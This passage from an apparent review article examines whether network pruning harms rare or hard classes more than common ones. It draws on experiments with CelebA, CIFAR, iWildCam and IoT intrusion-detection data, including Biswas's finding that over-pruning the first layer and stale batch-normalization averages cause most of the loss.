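Meyer and Wong (2022), in *A Fair Loss Function for Network Pruning*, trained ResNet-18 to sort CelebA photographs into blond and not blond. They trained it on three subsets with different mixes of images, then permanently removed parts of the networks.

The balanced subset has as many male as non-male images (the dataset's own categories) and as many blond as non-blond ones. It contains 3.41% of the training images, four times the 0.85% that show blond men. This suggests Meyer and Wong used all of the roughly 1,400 images of blond men and as many images from each of the other three groups. They then added images to make two uneven subsets, one with five times as many non-male as male images and one with five times as many non-blond as blond images.

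They measured AUC separately for male and non-male faces. Before pruning, it was already lower for male faces in every case:

| Training subset | AUC, male | AUC, non-male | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.956 | 0.971 | 0.015 |
| Five times as many non-male images | 0.948 | 0.973 | 0.025 |
| Five times as many non-blond images | 0.918 | 0.958 | 0.040 |

Meyer and Wong then removed whole filters, groups of weights that each detect one pattern, until the networks needed roughly 8, 32 or 128 times fewer arithmetic operations. They used two methods to choose the filters. One learns which filters to keep by restricting the flow of information through the network, and the other estimates how much the loss would change without each filter. They retrained the networks afterward.

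AUC fell more for male faces than for non-male faces with both methods and all three subsets, even when the two groups were equally common. The difference was smaller with the balanced subset than with the full training set. Meyer and Wong conclude that the dataset's makeup only partly explains why pruning affects the groups unequally.

In the subset with extra non-male images, male faces made up a sixth of the data instead of half, yet the pruned networks performed better on both groups than those trained on the balanced subset. With the first method, the improvement was larger for non-male faces. The number of male images was the same, but the training set was three times as large, so having more data overall may have helped the male group more than its smaller share hurt it. The experiment can't separate these two effects because Meyer and Wong added images instead of replacing them.

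Only the subset with extra non-blond images is directly relevant to the hypothesis about rare classes, because gender defines subgroups, not classes. But AUC combines both classes into one number, so the results can't show whether pruning harmed the blond class more than the non-blond class. Measuring recall on each class before and after pruning would have answered that question for a mild imbalance of 5 to 1.

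Meyer and Wong also trained networks to classify skin conditions using only photographs of light skin, and tested them on medium and dark skin. A dense ResNet-34 had an AUC of 0.82 for medium skin and 0.73 for dark skin. Pruning didn't widen this gap, and the networks' performance changed more for medium skin than for dark skin. This shows that pruning doesn't always harm the weakest group most. The result is weak evidence about the effect of class frequency, because neither group had any training images.

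### Imbalance at three different stages

In ordinary practice, the same uneven dataset can affect a pruned network at three stages. It determines what the network learns in training, may influence which weights the pruning method removes, and determines what the network relearns in retraining. Each stage could harm a rare class, and researchers who use one dataset throughout can't tell which stage is responsible.

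Two experiments start with a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 and restrict the data only afterward. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Model with Few Class-Imbalance Samples*, use a small, uneven set of images for compression. Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, leave out one class entirely. The near tests therefore differ in where the imbalance enters:

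| Experiment | Original training | Choosing what to remove | Retraining | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Long-tailed | Uses no data | None after the final pruning | Change in features |
| Meyer and Wong | Altered subset | Same subset | Same subset | AUC by gender |
| Wu and colleagues | Full dataset | Long-tailed | Long-tailed | Overall accuracy |
| Chee and colleagues, magnitude pruning | Full dataset | Uses no data | One class missing | Recall by class |
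| Chee and colleagues, their own method | Full dataset | One class missing | None | Recall by class |

Magnitude pruning ranks weights without using data, so class imbalance can affect the ranking only through the weights that the original training produced. Other methods calculate each filter's importance from a set of images. Wu and colleagues write this importance as an average over the classes, weighted by each class's share of the images.

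Suppose one filter has an importance of 10 for trucks and 0 for everything else, while another has an importance of 1 for the other nine classes and 0 for trucks. If trucks make up a tenth of the images, the truck filter scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the other filter 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so a method that keeps only one of them keeps the truck filter. If trucks make up 1% of the images, the scores for the same network are 0.1 and 0.99, and the method removes the truck filter. An engineer could shift the scores the other way by computing them on minority data only.

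Downsampling could separate the effects of pruning from those of retraining. A researcher could train a network on long-tailed data, prune it by magnitude, and make two copies. They would then retrain one copy on the same long-tailed data and the other on the full dataset. If the rare classes recovered only in the second copy, a lack of examples during retraining would explain why they didn't recover in the first, and the network would still be able to relearn those classes at its reduced size.

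### Compressing a network with a handful of images

Wu and colleagues describe a small hospital that receives a trained network from a large hospital but can't obtain the patient data used to train it. The small hospital has to compress the network using its own small set of cases, which may include many patients with flu and hardly any with cancer.

To test the effect of such imbalance, they took a VGG-16 network trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and compressed it using 10, 20, 50 or 100 images. The images either were balanced across the ten classes or followed a long-tailed distribution. They tried four existing methods, which remove channels or whole blocks of layers and then train what remains, in most cases to imitate the original network. They averaged the results over five runs.

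Imbalance lowered overall accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.35 to 5.26 percentage points. The largest loss came from cross distillation, which trains each layer of the compressed network to reproduce the output of the original layer. With 20 images, its accuracy fell from 81.65% when the images were balanced to 76.39% when they were uneven. With 100 images, it lost only 1.32 points. PRACTISE, which removes whole blocks, lost between 0.35 and 1.13 points. Wu and colleagues used the amount of pruning recommended by each method's developers, so the differences between methods may partly reflect how much of the network each one removed.

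These results show that uneven data can reduce accuracy during compression even when the original training was balanced, but they don't show which classes were affected. A 5.26-point fall on a balanced test set of ten classes could mean that every class lost about 5 extra points, or that the three rarest each lost 17.5 extra points and the others lost none.

The nominal imbalance ratio of 100 is also impossible with so few images, because the largest class alone would need 100 for the smallest to have even one. If 100 images in total followed an exponential profile, the largest class would have about 40 and the smallest less than one. With only 10 images, about half of the classes would have none, so the experiment partly tests the effect of missing classes.

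Wu and colleagues also tried to correct the imbalance by adding unrelated images, which they labeled mostly as rare classes. Adding them only during compression helped more than adding them only during the final retraining, which suggests that imbalance does more damage during compression. But compression includes both choosing which filters to remove and training the compressed network to imitate the original, so the result doesn't show that the choice of filters causes the damage.

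### Retraining without one class

Chee and colleagues trained VGG-16 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, then pruned it to halve its arithmetic, using images from only nine of the classes. They compared magnitude pruning with their own method, which removes channels whose output can be reconstructed from other channels. For example, if a channel's output is always close to 0.6 times channel A's plus 0.4 times channel B's, the method removes that channel and adds 0.6 times its outgoing weights to A's and 0.4 times its outgoing weights to B's. The next layer then receives almost the same input as before.

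With this method and no retraining, recall on the missing class fell by only a few percent. The relationships between channels that held for nine classes evidently held well enough for the tenth. A class can therefore keep most of its recall even when none of its images are used for pruning, provided that the original training included plenty of them and the method preserves what the network computes.

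With magnitude pruning, by contrast, recall on the missing class fell almost to zero and stayed there, while the other nine classes recovered during retraining. The pruning step had damaged the whole network, not just the missing class. Immediately after pruning, the network agreed with the original on only about 10% of test images, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Retraining then repaired only the classes for which it had examples.

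Retraining can largely replace what the original network had learned. When Chee and colleagues retrained a magnitude-pruned network on all ten classes, its accuracy returned to 93.56%, but it agreed with the original on only 93.15% of test images. Two separately trained dense networks agreed on 93.02%. After this much retraining, the pruned network's mistakes differed from the original's almost as much as a new network's would. The number of examples a class has during retraining may therefore matter as much as the number it had in the original training.

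Retraining on nine classes could also make an unpruned network stop recognizing the tenth, since every training example rewards it for choosing one of the other nine labels. Chee and colleagues don't report results for a dense network retrained on the same nine classes, so the experiment doesn't show how much pruning contributed.

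## Is the cause rarity or difficulty?

Rare classes may lose more from pruning simply because they are hard. On this view, pruning most harms the classes the dense network already recognizes poorly, whatever their size. Rare classes are often among them, so damage would correlate with rarity even if the number of training examples had no further effect. A dataset with equal-sized classes can test this. If rarity were the only cause, pruning should not consistently harm any class there more than the others. If difficulty is a cause, the classes that were already weak should fall further behind.

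### Pruning on balanced datasets

Good and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are equal or nearly equal in size. They used a small network, LeNet-5, for the first two datasets and ResNets with 20 to 110 layers for the CIFAR datasets. In each setting they trained 30 networks, pruned them by factors of 2 to 50, and retrained them. They calculated the slope α, which is above 1 if the gaps between class recall and overall accuracy have grown relative to accuracy.

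The table shows their results for magnitude pruning of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. The last column, calculated from their averages, is for a class whose recall starts 10 points below overall accuracy.

| Reduction in size | Sparsity | Slope α | 99% confidence interval for α | Overall accuracy | Gap to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | | | 89.3% | 10.0 points |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.93 | Entirely below 1 | 89.7% | 9.3 points |
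| 4 times | 75% | 0.95 | Entirely below 1 | 89.3% | 9.5 points |
| 10 times | 90% | 1.06 | Entirely above 1 | 88.1% | 10.4 points |
| 20 times | 95% | 1.24 | Entirely above 1 | 85.8% | 11.9 points |
| 50 times | 98% | 1.79 | Entirely above 1 | 78.7% | 15.8 points |

The last column matters because α rises above 1 even if every class loses the same number of points. The gap also widens in points, so the effect isn't an artifact of how α is calculated. At 98% sparsity, the weak class has lost about 16 points of recall, while overall accuracy has fallen by less than 11 points.

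The effect was stronger on harder tasks and in smaller networks. The confidence interval was entirely above 1 from 90% sparsity on both CIFAR datasets, from 95% on Fashion-MNIST, and only at 98% on MNIST. Among the ResNets, the smaller ones generally had steeper slopes at high sparsity, although ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 didn't differ significantly. Good and colleagues suggest that a small pruned network lacks the capacity to recognize all classes equally well.

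*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small, unpruned networks. It compares networks of different sizes on 100 classes with 100 test images each. As the networks grew, average recall on the five hardest classes rose from 10.2% to 52.6%, while recall on the five easiest started at 78.3% and rose by a factor of only about 1.2. The easiest classes had little room to improve, but the hardest also gained far more in percentage points. Limited capacity may therefore hurt hard classes most, whether the network was pruned or was small from the start.

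Good and colleagues also tested two newer methods on CIFAR-10. The lottery ticket method removes a fifth of the remaining weights in each round, resets the others to their initial values and trains again. Its slope fell to 0.93 at 74% sparsity, rose past 1 between 91% and 93%, and reached 1.91 at 98.8%. CHIP, which removes whole channels, had a slope of 0.52 after removing 43% of the weights and 1.49 after removing 95%.

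### Does mild pruning really narrow the gaps?

Slopes below 1 mean that weak classes caught up slightly under mild pruning. Good and colleagues call this a corrective effect of pruning, but the extra training may explain much of it. With CHIP, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 93.4% with 43% of the weights removed. Removing weights is unlikely to add nearly five points by itself. A dense network given the same extra training would show how much pruning contributed, but Good and colleagues don't report one.

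Chance also makes the slope less than 1. A class that did unusually badly in one training run tends to do better after retraining, even if pruning has no effect on it. Chance can't fully explain the slope for magnitude pruning, because the variance of recall between classes also fell, from 0.0038 to 0.0034 at 50% sparsity.

### What random pruning does

Under random pruning, the slopes on CIFAR-10 were all negative, between −0.76 and −1.40, so classes that started above average tended to end up below it. But the relationship was very weak. Dense recall explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in recall after pruning, compared with 87% to 98% under magnitude pruning.

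This doesn't mean that random pruning treats classes equally. The variance of recall between classes rose from 0.0038 to between 0.13 and 0.23, far more than under magnitude pruning, which reached only 0.014 at 98% sparsity. The gaps widened enormously, but the classes that lost most were not reliably the ones that had been weakest. (The variances need some caution. The one listed for CIFAR-100 before pruning, 0.0004, is smaller than sampling error alone would produce with 100 test images per class.)

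The comparison with random pruning is imperfect evidence that falling accuracy alone doesn't explain the steeper slopes, because the randomly pruned networks were much less accurate. Their accuracy was 64.5% at 50% sparsity, while magnitude-pruned networks still reached 78.7% at 98% sparsity. Comparing networks with the same overall accuracy would be a fairer test.

### What balanced data can and cannot rule out

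The balanced experiments show that a class doesn't have to be rare for pruning to harm it more than others. Biswas goes further and writes that Good and colleagues "proved" that this distortion is inherent to pruning. But Good and colleagues' evidence is statistical, and in their experiments the gaps usually narrowed at low sparsity.

The experiments also can't show that rarity is harmless, because class frequency doesn't vary in a balanced dataset. In a long-tailed dataset, rarity might add to the damage from difficulty. Classes of equal size can also differ in variety, so some of the apparent difficulty may come from rare examples within a class.

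### Sparse networks with little added bias

In 2023, Iofinova and colleagues showed that even very sparse networks need not be much more biased than dense ones. They gradually removed ResNet-18's smallest weights while training it on CelebA's 40 attributes, and averaged the results over five runs. At 95% sparsity, average AUC was 81.5%, one point higher than in the dense networks.

Their main measure, bias amplification, measures how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group of people. If men make up 70% of the people labeled as having a big nose in the data, but 75% of the people the network labels that way, the bias amplification is 5 points. For the category "male", the average over attributes was 1.7 points in the dense networks, 2.1 at 90% sparsity, 2.4 at 95% and 4.0 at 99.5%. Amplification grew less for youth and chubbiness, and hardly changed for pale skin.

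The low figures depended on training one network to predict all 40 attributes. Dense networks trained to recognize only oval faces had an amplification of about 15 points for "male", compared with 4 for the jointly trained ones. Pruning hardly changed the amplification in the single-attribute networks, but at 99.5% sparsity it reached 17 points in the jointly trained networks, which removed the advantage of joint training. MobileNet, a smaller network, showed the same trends at slightly lower sparsity.

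Two properties of the dense network helped predict the pruned network's bias. The first was the dense network's own bias amplification, which explained about 73% of the variation in amplification between attributes at the highest sparsity levels. The second was uncertainty, which Iofinova and colleagues define as a score between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Images whose usual label changed after pruning were much more likely than others to have uncertain scores in the dense network. For attributes whose bias the dense network already amplified, the researchers replaced the pruned network's labels with the correct ones on the images with the most uncertain dense scores. Replacing the labels for 5% of images reduced average amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and replacing them for 10% reduced it by 35%.

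These results concern groups of people and how often networks give them a label, so they aren't direct measurements of recall on rare classes. Iofinova and colleagues came closer to that with iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 kinds of animal. Some classes have fewer than 10 training images and others more than 1,000. Recall, averaged so that every class counts equally, changed as follows:

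| Test photographs | Dense | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cameras used in training | 53.1% | 53.3% | 51.2% | 50.4% | 45.4% |
| From other cameras | 39.6% | 40.1% | 40.0% | 38.6% | 35.5% |

A collapse across many rare classes would lower these averages, since every class counts equally, whether it has 5 images or 5,000. There was no sign of such a collapse up to 95% sparsity. But the averages can't show which classes account for the losses at 98%, and pruning can't lower the recall of a class that the dense network never recognized.

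### Three ways damage can arise

Rarity can harm a class by making it harder to classify. A dense network trained on few examples of a class recognizes it less often and with smaller margins, so pruning changes more of the predicted labels for that class. This explanation fits the part of Tran and colleagues' theory that concerns distance to the decision boundary.

Rarity itself might also make a class more vulnerable to pruning, even if the dense network recognizes that class as well as any other. The class might depend on smaller weights, which magnitude pruning removes first, or have too few examples to recover during retraining. Neither weakness would show in the class's recall before pruning.

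A class can also be hard for reasons unrelated to its frequency, and changing that difficulty can change the damage from pruning. Researchers normally crop CelebA photographs around the face, which often hides a necklace or necktie that the people who labeled the photographs could see. Iofinova and colleagues repeated their experiment with uncropped photographs of the same people. The labels stayed the same, so the attributes were exactly as rare as before, but more of the necklaces and neckties were visible. At 99.5% sparsity, bias amplification between neckties and age fell from 8.7 points to 3.1. For necklaces at 98% to 99.5% sparsity, the distortion fell from between 21 and 34 points to between 3 and 6.

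A simplified numerical example shows how the paths combine. Suppose that cutting a class's training examples to a tenth lowers its dense recall by 20 points, that every point of lower dense recall adds 0.3 points to the damage from pruning, and that rarity adds another 2 points directly. The full effect of the cut is

0.3 × 20 + 2 = 8 points.

Now suppose the rare class is also intrinsically harder, which lowers its recall in the dense network by 10 points. That adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of damage, so the rare class loses 11 points more than the common one. Someone who compared only the two classes would attribute all 11 points to rarity. The correlations that Khalid and colleagues report for medical images have this weakness, because they can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

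Adjusting for dense recall, as Paganini did, is the opposite mistake if the aim is to measure the full effect of rarity. It removes the 3 points due to intrinsic difficulty, but also the 6 points that rarity caused by lowering dense recall, leaving only the 2 points it caused directly. If rarity had no direct effect, the adjusted estimate would be zero even though rarity had increased the damage by 6 points.

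The questions "does rarity matter?" and "does rarity matter beyond difficulty?" can have different answers. A hospital deciding whether to collect more X-rays of a rare disease needs the answer to the first, because more images could raise dense recall as well as remove any direct effect of rarity. Downsampling can answer that question. An engineer who already knows each class's dense recall needs the answer to the second to tell whether class sizes add useful information.

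### Matching classes on dense recall

One way to look for a direct effect of rarity is to compare rare and common classes that had the same recall before pruning. In the example above, the damage to two such classes would differ by 2 points if rarity were the only difference between them.

Having few training examples normally lowers a class's recall, so a rare class that reaches the same recall as a common one is probably easier to recognize, perhaps because it has a distinctive shape or color. If that also makes it more resistant to pruning in ways that recall doesn't capture, comparing classes with equal recall will understate the direct effect of rarity.

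Two classes with equal recall can also have unequal margins. Suppose a network with two possible labels has a recall of 80% on both classes, but its correct predictions have a probability of 0.55 in one class and 0.95 in the other. If pruning lowers those probabilities by 0.1, recall falls to zero in the first class and stays at 80% in the second. A comparison therefore has to match classes on the dense network's confidence as well as its recall.

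This test could also use the slope α. In a long-tailed dataset, a researcher could fit a line that predicts each class's pruned recall from its dense recall, then check whether the rare classes fall below it. In the CIFAR-10 results at 95% sparsity, a class with a dense recall of 79.3% would be expected to drop to about 73.9%. If a rare class with the same dense recall dropped to 68%, about 6 points of the loss would be damage that its dense recall didn't predict. The researcher should average dense recall over several training runs to reduce noise. No published study appears to have done this with naturally rare or deliberately downsampled classes.

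### Which is the better warning sign?

Recent studies compare several predictors of damage from pruning, but none appears to compare class frequency with the unpruned model's recall and confidence on the same long-tailed dataset. *As easy as PIE* (2025) examines texts to which pruned and unpruned language models give different labels. On Reuters, a dataset of news stories, these texts came disproportionately from the less frequent classes, and the unpruned models were also less accurate on them than on the dataset as a whole. Rarity and difficulty occurred together, so the result fits either explanation.

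*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares predictors of each class's accuracy loss in a pruned vision transformer, a type of image network. These include margin, gradient norm, confidence, accuracy before pruning and the size of the class's "circuit", the part of the network on which its predictions depend. Circuit size had a correlation of about 0.7 with margin, gradient norm and confidence, and was more strongly associated with accuracy loss than any of those three alone. At 90% sparsity, two pruning methods damaged largely the same classes (ρ = 0.81). At 70%, the differences were small. Retraining the network without pruning changed class accuracies about as much as adding pruning did, so there was little pruning-specific damage to predict.

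The results that Iofinova and colleagues publish for each CelebA attribute allow a rough comparison that includes frequency. For every attribute, they report how often the network predicts the less common label relative to how often it occurs, which limits its recall on that label. The table averages these figures for three overlapping groups of ten attributes:

| Attributes | Dense network | 99.5% sparsity | Fall |
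|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 90.3% | 80.5% | 9.8 points |
| Ten rarest | 89.3% | 80.6% | 8.7 points |
| Ten that the dense network most underpredicts | 75.0% | 54.8% | 20.2 points |
| Ten with the most uncertain dense scores | 86.5% | 67.2% | 19.3 points |

The rarest attributes fell slightly less than average, while the other two groups fell about twice as much. The four attributes that are both rare and heavily underpredicted (mustaches, double chins, pale skin and blurry photographs) fell by 15.6 points on average. The six other rare attributes, which include baldness, gray hair and hats, fell by 4. Oval faces, which are common but hard even for people to judge, fell by 32.5.

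This suggests that the dense network's performance on a label predicts harm from pruning better than the label's rarity does, at least in CelebA. But even baldness, CelebA's rarest attribute, appears in more than 3,000 training photographs, so none of its labels is as rare as pneumomediastinum is in the chest X-rays. The CelebA figures also measure how often a network assigns a label, not how often the network is right. In the chest X-rays, a disease's frequency alone had a correlation of up to 0.93 with the sparsity at which the disease lost a fifth of its average precision, and nobody has reported whether dense performance would have predicted that sparsity better.

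For an engineer about to prune a network, dense recall and confidence are the better first check. They can identify weak classes in balanced datasets, where class frequency can't, and they capture the part of rarity's effect that comes from making a class harder. But they need enough test images. If the true recall for a disease is 80%, an estimate from ten test cases has a standard error of about 13 points, so a fragile class could easily look safe. The number of training examples is known exactly, and for a class that small it may be the more reliable warning.

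## Does the harm depend on how the network is pruned?

The damage depends on which weights the pruning method removes, as well as on the frequency and difficulty of each class. In September 2026, Biswas pruned the same small networks to about 80% sparsity in several ways. One method damaged 17 of 34 classes. Keeping 154 more weights reduced that number to 2, and ranking all the network's weights together instead of layer by layer reduced it to none.

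### Different recipes at the same sparsity

The networks detect attacks on internet-connected devices such as cameras and smart plugs. Each record contains 39 measurements of a stretch of traffic, and the network gives it one of 34 labels: benign traffic or one of 33 kinds of attack. The main network is convolutional, meaning its first layer slides small filters along the list of measurements. This layer has 64 filters with three weights each, for a total of only 192 weights. The second layer has 24,576 weights and the last has 4,352.

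Uniform pruning removes the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer. Global pruning ranks the weights of all the layers together and removes the smallest 80%, so some layers lose a larger share than others. After pruning in a single step, Biswas retrained the networks for eight passes through the data. In the gradual versions, Biswas increased the share of removed weights over eight passes, during which removed weights could return, and then trained the networks for two more passes.

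The table shows averages over five separately trained networks. Macro-F1 is 2PR/(P + R) averaged over the classes. R is a class's recall, and P is its precision, the share of records the network assigns to the class that belong to it.

| Recipe | Weights left in first, second and last layers | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 192 / 24,576 / 4,352 | 0.542 | |
| Uniform | 38 / 4,915 / 870 | 0.271 | 17 |
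| Uniform, first layer spared | 192 / 4,915 / 870 | 0.529 | 2 |
| Global | 136 / 2,598 / 3,090 | 0.527 | 0 |
| Gradual uniform | 38 / 4,915 / 870 | 0.377 | 8 |
| Gradual global | 132 / 2,732 / 2,960 | 0.512 | 0 |

Leaving the first layer unpruned keeps only 0.5% more of the network's weights but prevents almost all of the loss. Global pruning keeps 71% of the first layer without a rule to protect it, because the weights there are larger than most of those in the second layer. Gradual pruning reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. It allowed removed weights to return, but none in the first layer did.

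Uniform pruning lowered overall accuracy from 70.8% to 55.2%, a drop an engineer would have noticed. But the F1 score for the simpler task of telling attacks from benign traffic rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972. The pruned network missed fewer attacks because it flagged more traffic of every kind. On average, it flagged 56.3% of benign records as attacks, compared with 28.6% for the dense network.

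The damaging method is not unusual. The pruning toolkit in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, shows how to prune one layer at a time before it introduces global pruning. Biswas also looked at three recent papers on pruned intrusion detectors, and none reports leaving the first layer unpruned.

### Ruling out a shortage of weights

To test whether the convolutional network collapsed because 5,823 weights are too few to distinguish 34 classes, Biswas pruned two other kinds of network to similar sizes. Both lost less macro-F1 than the convolutional network's 0.271, even with fewer weights. A multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it, lost only 0.013 with 5,145 weights left and 0.022 with 3,007, and no class was damaged in either case. A small transformer, which was less accurate than the convolutional network before pruning, lost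 0.096 with 3,987 weights left, and eight classes were damaged.

The perceptron's first layer has 9,984 weights and keeps 998 of them at 90% sparsity. This suggests that the convolutional network collapses because uniform pruning leaves its first layer with so few weights.

### Filters with no input

A filter with three weights stops responding to the traffic only when it loses all three. If weights were removed at random at sparsity s, the probability of this would be s³, or 0.51 at 80% sparsity, so about 31 of the 64 filters would keep at least one weight. Magnitude pruning left about 35 such filters, most with only one weight. The other 29 gave the same output for every record, so they passed no information about the traffic to the rest of the network.

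Biswas varied the sparsity of the first layer while keeping the other two at 80%:

| First-layer sparsity | Weights left | Connected filters | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 192 | 64 | 0.529 | 2 |
| 20% | 154 | 64 | 0.527 | 1 |
| 50% | 96 | 58 | 0.487 | 4 |
| 80% | 38 | 35 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 90% | 19 | 19 | 0.074 | 25 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 0.016 | 25 |

Between the first row and the last, the network loses only 182 more weights, but it goes from nearly full performance to almost none.

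The number of weights and the number of connected filters fall together in this table, so it can't show which of them matters. Biswas therefore kept 96 weights and distributed them in three ways. Macro-F1 fell by 0.018 with all 64 filters connected, by 0.055 with the 58 that magnitude pruning leaves, and by 0.212 with only 32. The number of connected filters therefore matters even when the number of weights stays the same. This effect has a limit, because a filter with a single weight can only rescale its input. With 38 weights, giving 38 filters one weight each was no better than magnitude pruning.

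If leaving too few weights in the first layer causes the collapse, then doing the same to the second architecture, the perceptron, should make it collapse too. With 192 weights left in that layer, the perceptron lost 0.058 and four classes were damaged. With 38 left, it lost 0.323 and 18 classes were damaged, slightly more than in the convolutional network.

Biswas judged 72 criteria written down before the experiments, and 34 were not met. One failed prediction was that the collapse would begin at the same number of surviving weights regardless of the first layer's width. With 38 weights left, a network with 32 filters lost 0.047, while one with 128 filters lost 0.318. The share of connected filters predicted the loss better. Losses were at most 0.055 when more than about 85% of the filters were connected, and at least 0.106 when fewer than about 65% were. Widening the first layer therefore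 doesn't prevent the problem, because uniform pruning to 80% disconnects about half of the filters at any width.

### Wrong averages in the surviving filters

Disconnected filters turn out to explain only a small part of the loss directly. Most of it comes from the next step in the network, batch normalization, which puts each filter's output x on a standard scale:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's output, and γ and β are numbers the network learns in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of 4,096 records. The program also keeps a running average of each, replacing a tenth of the old value after every batch. The finished network uses these saved averages. If the averages are wrong, a network can work well during training and fail afterward.

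This happened in the uniformly pruned networks. Biswas recalculated the averages by passing about 800,000 training records through the retrained networks, without using labels or changing any weights. Macro-F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502, recovering 85% of the loss from pruning, and the number of damaged classes fell from 17 to 1. In the worst of the five networks, macro-F1 rose from 0.009 to 0.519.

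Errors in only a few normalization statistics caused the harm. Correcting the means alone produced the whole gain, and correcting only the first normalization layer produced 98% of it. The disconnected filters had exactly the right means because their output never changes. Half of the connected filters had means off by no more than 0.001 standard deviations, but the worst was off by 0.77. An error that large shifts the filter's normalized output for every record, so the later layers receive values unlike those they were trained on.

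Recalculating the running averages made almost no difference to the networks whose first layer had been spared or that had been pruned globally. It also didn't help the uniformly pruned networks before retraining, when their macro-F1 was below 0.01. The averages therefore become wrong when a network is retrained with a heavily pruned first layer. Biswas suggests that they become noisy when only a few filters carry the information about rare classes, but did not measure this.

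In the perceptron, the same repair recovered only 44% to 65% of the loss. Each of its first-layer weights connects one measurement to one unit, so if 38 weights survived at random, they would cover about 24 of the 39 measurements. Correcting the averages cannot restore measurements that the network no longer receives.

### Were the damaged classes the rare ones?

Biswas reports losses for each class but not how many training records each class had. The best available substitute is the full dataset from which the records came, CICIoT2023, which Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *CICIoT2023*, recorded in a laboratory with 105 devices. Its largest class has 7,200,504 records of one kind of flood, an attack that overwhelms a device with traffic. Its smallest has 1,252 uploading attacks, which gives an imbalance ratio of about 5,750. Combining these counts with Biswas's losses gives:

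| Classes by size in the full dataset | Damaged by uniform pruning | Average drop in recall, uniform | First layer spared | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rarest (1,252 to 13,064 records) | 0 of 8 | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Next 8 (23,426 to 178,911) | 8 of 8 | 36.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 18 most common (285,104 to 7,200,504) | 9 of 18 | 26.6 points | 0.2 points | −0.1 points |

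By Biswas's definition of damage, the rarest classes were damaged least, but seven of the eight had almost no recall even before pruning, although Biswas gave rare classes extra weight in training. As first-layer sparsity rises, these seven classes' recall losses level off at between 0.2 and 5.3 points, presumably because recall has reached zero. Their recall before pruning must therefore have been about 5% or less, and it averaged about 2.4%.

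Measured by the relative drop in recall, however, every pruning method harmed the rarest classes most. Uniform pruning removed about 96% of these seven classes' small recall, pruning with the first layer spared removed about 76%, and global pruning removed about 48%. In practice, a fall from 2.4% to 0.6% hardly matters, because the dense network already missed nearly all of these attacks.

Among the 27 classes that the dense network recognized at least some of the time, uniform pruning damaged eight of the nine smallest but only nine of the 18 largest. This is weak evidence that rarity matters, because a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 6% of the time if class size made no difference.

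The two classes still damaged when the first layer was not pruned are among the most common in the dataset: UDP floods from several machines, the second largest class, and TCP floods from a single machine, the ninth largest. (UDP and TCP are two standard ways of sending data.) The network has trouble telling single-machine floods, which Neto and colleagues launched from one small computer, from distributed floods of the same type, which they launched from several. TCP floods from one machine lost 20.5 points of recall, while those from several machines gained 18. UDP floods from several machines lost 16.5 points, while those from one machine gained 9.9. Pruning seems to have changed which of two similar labels the network assigns, so the damage comes from the difficulty of telling these classes apart rather than from rarity.

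These comparisons depend on approximate class sizes. Biswas used a subset of 3.7 million records and evidently kept a larger share of the rare classes than of the common ones. A proportional subset would have had about 27 test records of ping sweeps, the second-rarest class, too few to produce the average loss of 0.2 points that Biswas reports. The imbalance in training was therefore probably much milder than 5,750 to 1.

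*Intrusion Detection Framework for Internet of Things with Rule Induction* (Adewole, Jacobsson and Davidsson, 2025) reports similar counts for every class in the dataset except vulnerability scans, for which it lists 357,583 records instead of 37,382. If that figure is right, uniform pruning damaged all seven classes in the middle group and 10 of the 19 most common, so the pattern is unchanged.

### How far the result carries

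Biswas attributes about 95% of the loss under uniform pruning to excessive pruning of the first layer, because sparing that layer reduced the loss from 0.271 to 0.013. On a second traffic dataset, with 10 classes, sparing it reduced the loss from 0.256 to 0.065, or by about 75%. Pruning the first layer caused most of the loss in both cases, but the proportion evidently varies by dataset.

The same failure is unlikely in the large image networks behind most of the evidence on rare classes. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters with 147 weights each. If uniform pruning removed 95% of these weights at random, each filter would have about a 0.05% chance (0.95¹⁴⁷) of losing them all. Hooker and colleagues' networks were at even less risk because the standard implementation of their method leaves the first layer unpruned, as Biswas points out. Compact image networks such as MobileNet may be more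 vulnerable because many of their filters have only nine weights. If pruning removed 90% of the weights at random, about 39% of these filters would lose all nine.

Other pruned networks could also have wrong averages. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, and Holste and colleagues pruned it without retraining. Unless someone recalculates the saved averages, they still describe the dense network, although pruning has changed the outputs of its filters. Biswas cites Saikumar and Varghese (2025), who found that networks pruned in one step can fail because their internal signals lose variance, and who repaired them without updating any trainable weights. Recalculating the averages in the pruned chest X-ray networks would show how much of the loss on rare diseases this can repair.

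Updating a network's averages after pruning probably wouldn't remove the whole pattern. Khalid and colleagues compared four pruning methods on medical images, and rare diseases also lost more performance than common ones under the two methods that prune before training. Those networks had a full course of training to update their averages.

A large loss at high sparsity doesn't by itself show that the network has become too small to recognize its rare classes. Pruning the same network to the same sparsity with a different recipe helps identify the cause. If the losses mostly disappear, as they did here, the first recipe caused them. If the same classes lose about as much under several recipes, the cause is more likely a shortage of capacity or something about the classes themselves. Large differences between training runs can also point to the recipe. Under uniform pruning, macro-F1 had a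 standard deviation of 0.164 between the five networks, compared with 0.012 when the first layer was spared and 0.007 under global pruning.

### Pruning as a way to help rare classes

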